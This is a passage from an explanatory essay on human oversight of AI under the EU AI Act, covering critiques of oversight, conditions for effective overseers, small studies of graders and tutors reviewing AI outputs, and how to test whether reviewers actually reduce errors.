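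The EDPS illustrates the need for authority with the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Even people with formal authority may be afraid to override a system, because a wrong override is a personal mistake, while following the system when it is wrong is a mistake they share with everybody else.

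The last assumption is that people and machines work better together. The EDPS points out that combining them can also be slow, biased and inflexible at once. Its example is weak, though. It attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that the software involved existed, so they could hardly have relied on it too much.

Green's argument is strong against policies that merely require a person to be present. It is less convincing as a general claim about what people can do, because the Swedish radiologists often overruled the software's most serious warnings, and the screening results were good. The AI Act also partly answers his argument, since Article 14 describes oversight as a protection especially against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality.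 A provider therefore cannot legally use human review to excuse a bad model, but whether providers do so in practice will depend on how strictly the authorities check the other requirements.

### What would make oversight work

The philosopher and computer scientist Sarah Sterz and colleagues replied in 2024 with four conditions, all of which a person must meet to be an effective overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The last column compares them with Articles 14 and 26.

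| Condition | Meaning | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Having the means to intervene and reduce the risk | Override and stop functions; authority |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough to recognise the risk and deal with it | Understanding and interpreting the system; competence and training |
| Self-control | Being in charge of one's own conduct, and not exhausted or drunk, for example | Partly, through awareness of automation bias and "necessary support" |
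| Fitting intentions | Being motivated to do the job properly | No explicit duty |

These four conditions help identify the weak point in an oversight arrangement. The Ethiopian pilots lacked causal power once they could no longer turn the hand wheel, and the Dutch benefit reviewers lacked epistemic access because they could not see what a score was based on. The conditions do not specify how much knowledge or motivation is enough, so an organisation can too easily claim to meet all four.

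Green proposed moving the main responsibility from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. This process would have forced the Australian government to put income averaging in writing and defend it, which its officials had taken care to avoid.

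Institutions also matter after a system is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-written report about one patient. Systemic oversight is a developer noticing that accuracy is drifting across many patients and retraining the system. Compliance oversight is a compliance officer who can order the retraining if the developer does not do it. The tribunal that corrected individual Robodebt debts was a version of the first layer. More layers do not solve the problem if the people in charge want a faulty system to continue.

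### Two studies of oversight as a job

The AI Act neglects motivation, the condition that Faas and colleagues have studied most closely. In the 2025 workshops, twelve people with grading experience worked in four groups of three to oversee software that had marked student tests in programming or psychology. Each participant received 82 answers with the software's marks and had 20 minutes to check them, or less than 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, the groups designed a better interface on paper.

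Most participants started by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the software's. They soon found that they didn't have enough time for this and that it saved them no work. Some felt useless, bored or frustrated. One participant said they fell back into marking because the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam.

The groups then turned to checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks, no marks or a mark just below the pass line. This is more practical, but the choice of answers affects who benefits. A teacher who checks only full marks can only lower them, as one participant noticed with some guilt. Another looked for students who had failed because of the software's mistakes, and felt better about the work.

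Their designs reflected this experience. Every group added a way to sort or group the answers. Two left out the "accept" button for single answers so that users would not feel obliged to review every one, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Some wanted to start with the marks the software was least confident about. This is efficient if the software's confidence is reliable, but it means users check the mistakes made with high confidence last.

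Because oversight can go on for years, much longer than an afternoon workshop, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum, the tutors together would have read about 480 conversations in twelve weeks, while the course produced 2,493 interactions in all.

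The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors considered the workload manageable and liked being free to work in their own way. But they found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Their doubts were justified, because the course used the comments to change the assistant only once, in week 9.

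In the same week, the researchers gave the tutors a new filter for choosing which conversations to read and a discussion page for sharing interesting ones, which they had already been doing through private channels. The tutors valued both. Between the two workshops, ratings of mastery, roughly the sense of understanding the job and doing it well, rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. However, all but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, perhaps because sharing had made them notice what was missing. They remained unsure whether their work had any effect.

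The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and a better screen could not solve that problem. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the course has to set the standard. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation sets it.

The evidence is thin, with twelve people in one study and eight in the other. The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when they had their own exams. Neither study counted how many of the AI's mistakes people caught, so it is unclear whether a more enjoyable interface is also more effective. The findings still suggest that regularly telling overseers what happened as a result of their interventions could be an easy improvement.

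Software could also reduce the repetition by choosing what people review. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients. Automatic checks look for problems such as a dose that contradicts the medical record, and send doubtful texts to a person before release. Reviewers would see fewer texts and have a reason to look at each one. But the researchers have not tested the system with users, and nobody would review a mistake that the checks fail to detect.

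### Testing whether oversight works

An authority could check compliance with Article 14 by using a checklist to confirm, for example, that the product has a stop button, the instructions mention automation bias, and the overseer attended a course. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such checklists with far more resource-intensive experiments that measure how effective oversight is. A checklist can reveal that a stop button is missing, but only an experiment can show whether people would press one at the right time.

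One such experiment is to hide known errors in the overseer's normal work, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The errors should resemble those that the system really makes, and testers have to remove them before they can affect anybody. Testers would then measure three things:

- the share of the wrong outputs that she catches
- the share of the correct outputs that she wrongly overrides
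- the time she takes, compared with the time before the output has an effect

The second measure is easy to forget, but omitting it can reverse the result. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers check the same claims. Each claim has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong answer always corrects it.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
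| Wrong decisions caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 135 | 49 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 105 | 39 |

Reviewer A leaves the office with more than twice as many wrong decisions as it would have had without her. She overrides the software almost three times as often as B and catches more of its mistakes, but she also changes 95 correct decisions to wrong ones.

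In general, a reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

share of outputs that are wrong × share of those caught > share of outputs that are correct × share of those wrongly overridden

If 5% of the outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, she does more harm than good once she overrides more than 4.2% of the correct outputs. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to 0.8%. Better software therefore makes it harder for an equally skilled reviewer to improve the results.

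Counting errors assumes that they all do equal harm. Suppose the software's mistakes leave families without money for months, whereas the office notices and corrects the reviewers' mistakes within days. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as an added one, the harm is 500 units without a reviewer, 195 with A and 219 with B. A is now the best choice. Testers therefore have to decide how to weigh the errors before they see the results, or they can choose weights that justify whichever reviewer they already have. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a better way to judge it than the number of overrides.

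A realistic test takes many hours. People find rare errors harder to spot, so a test in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong will make reviewers look better than they are. If the real error rate is 1%, testers need 5,000 outputs to include 50 errors, which takes about 42 hours at 30 seconds per output. Even then, a reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A small school cannot do this for every product, but the provider could combine results from many customers, and each customer could run a smaller test to look for serious local problems, such as a reviewer who has no time to read the outputs.

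The method also needs outputs with known correct answers, so it works for arithmetic in a benefit claim but not for the statistics tutors, who disagreed about what a good answer was. The course would have to decide what counted as a mistake before anyone could measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.
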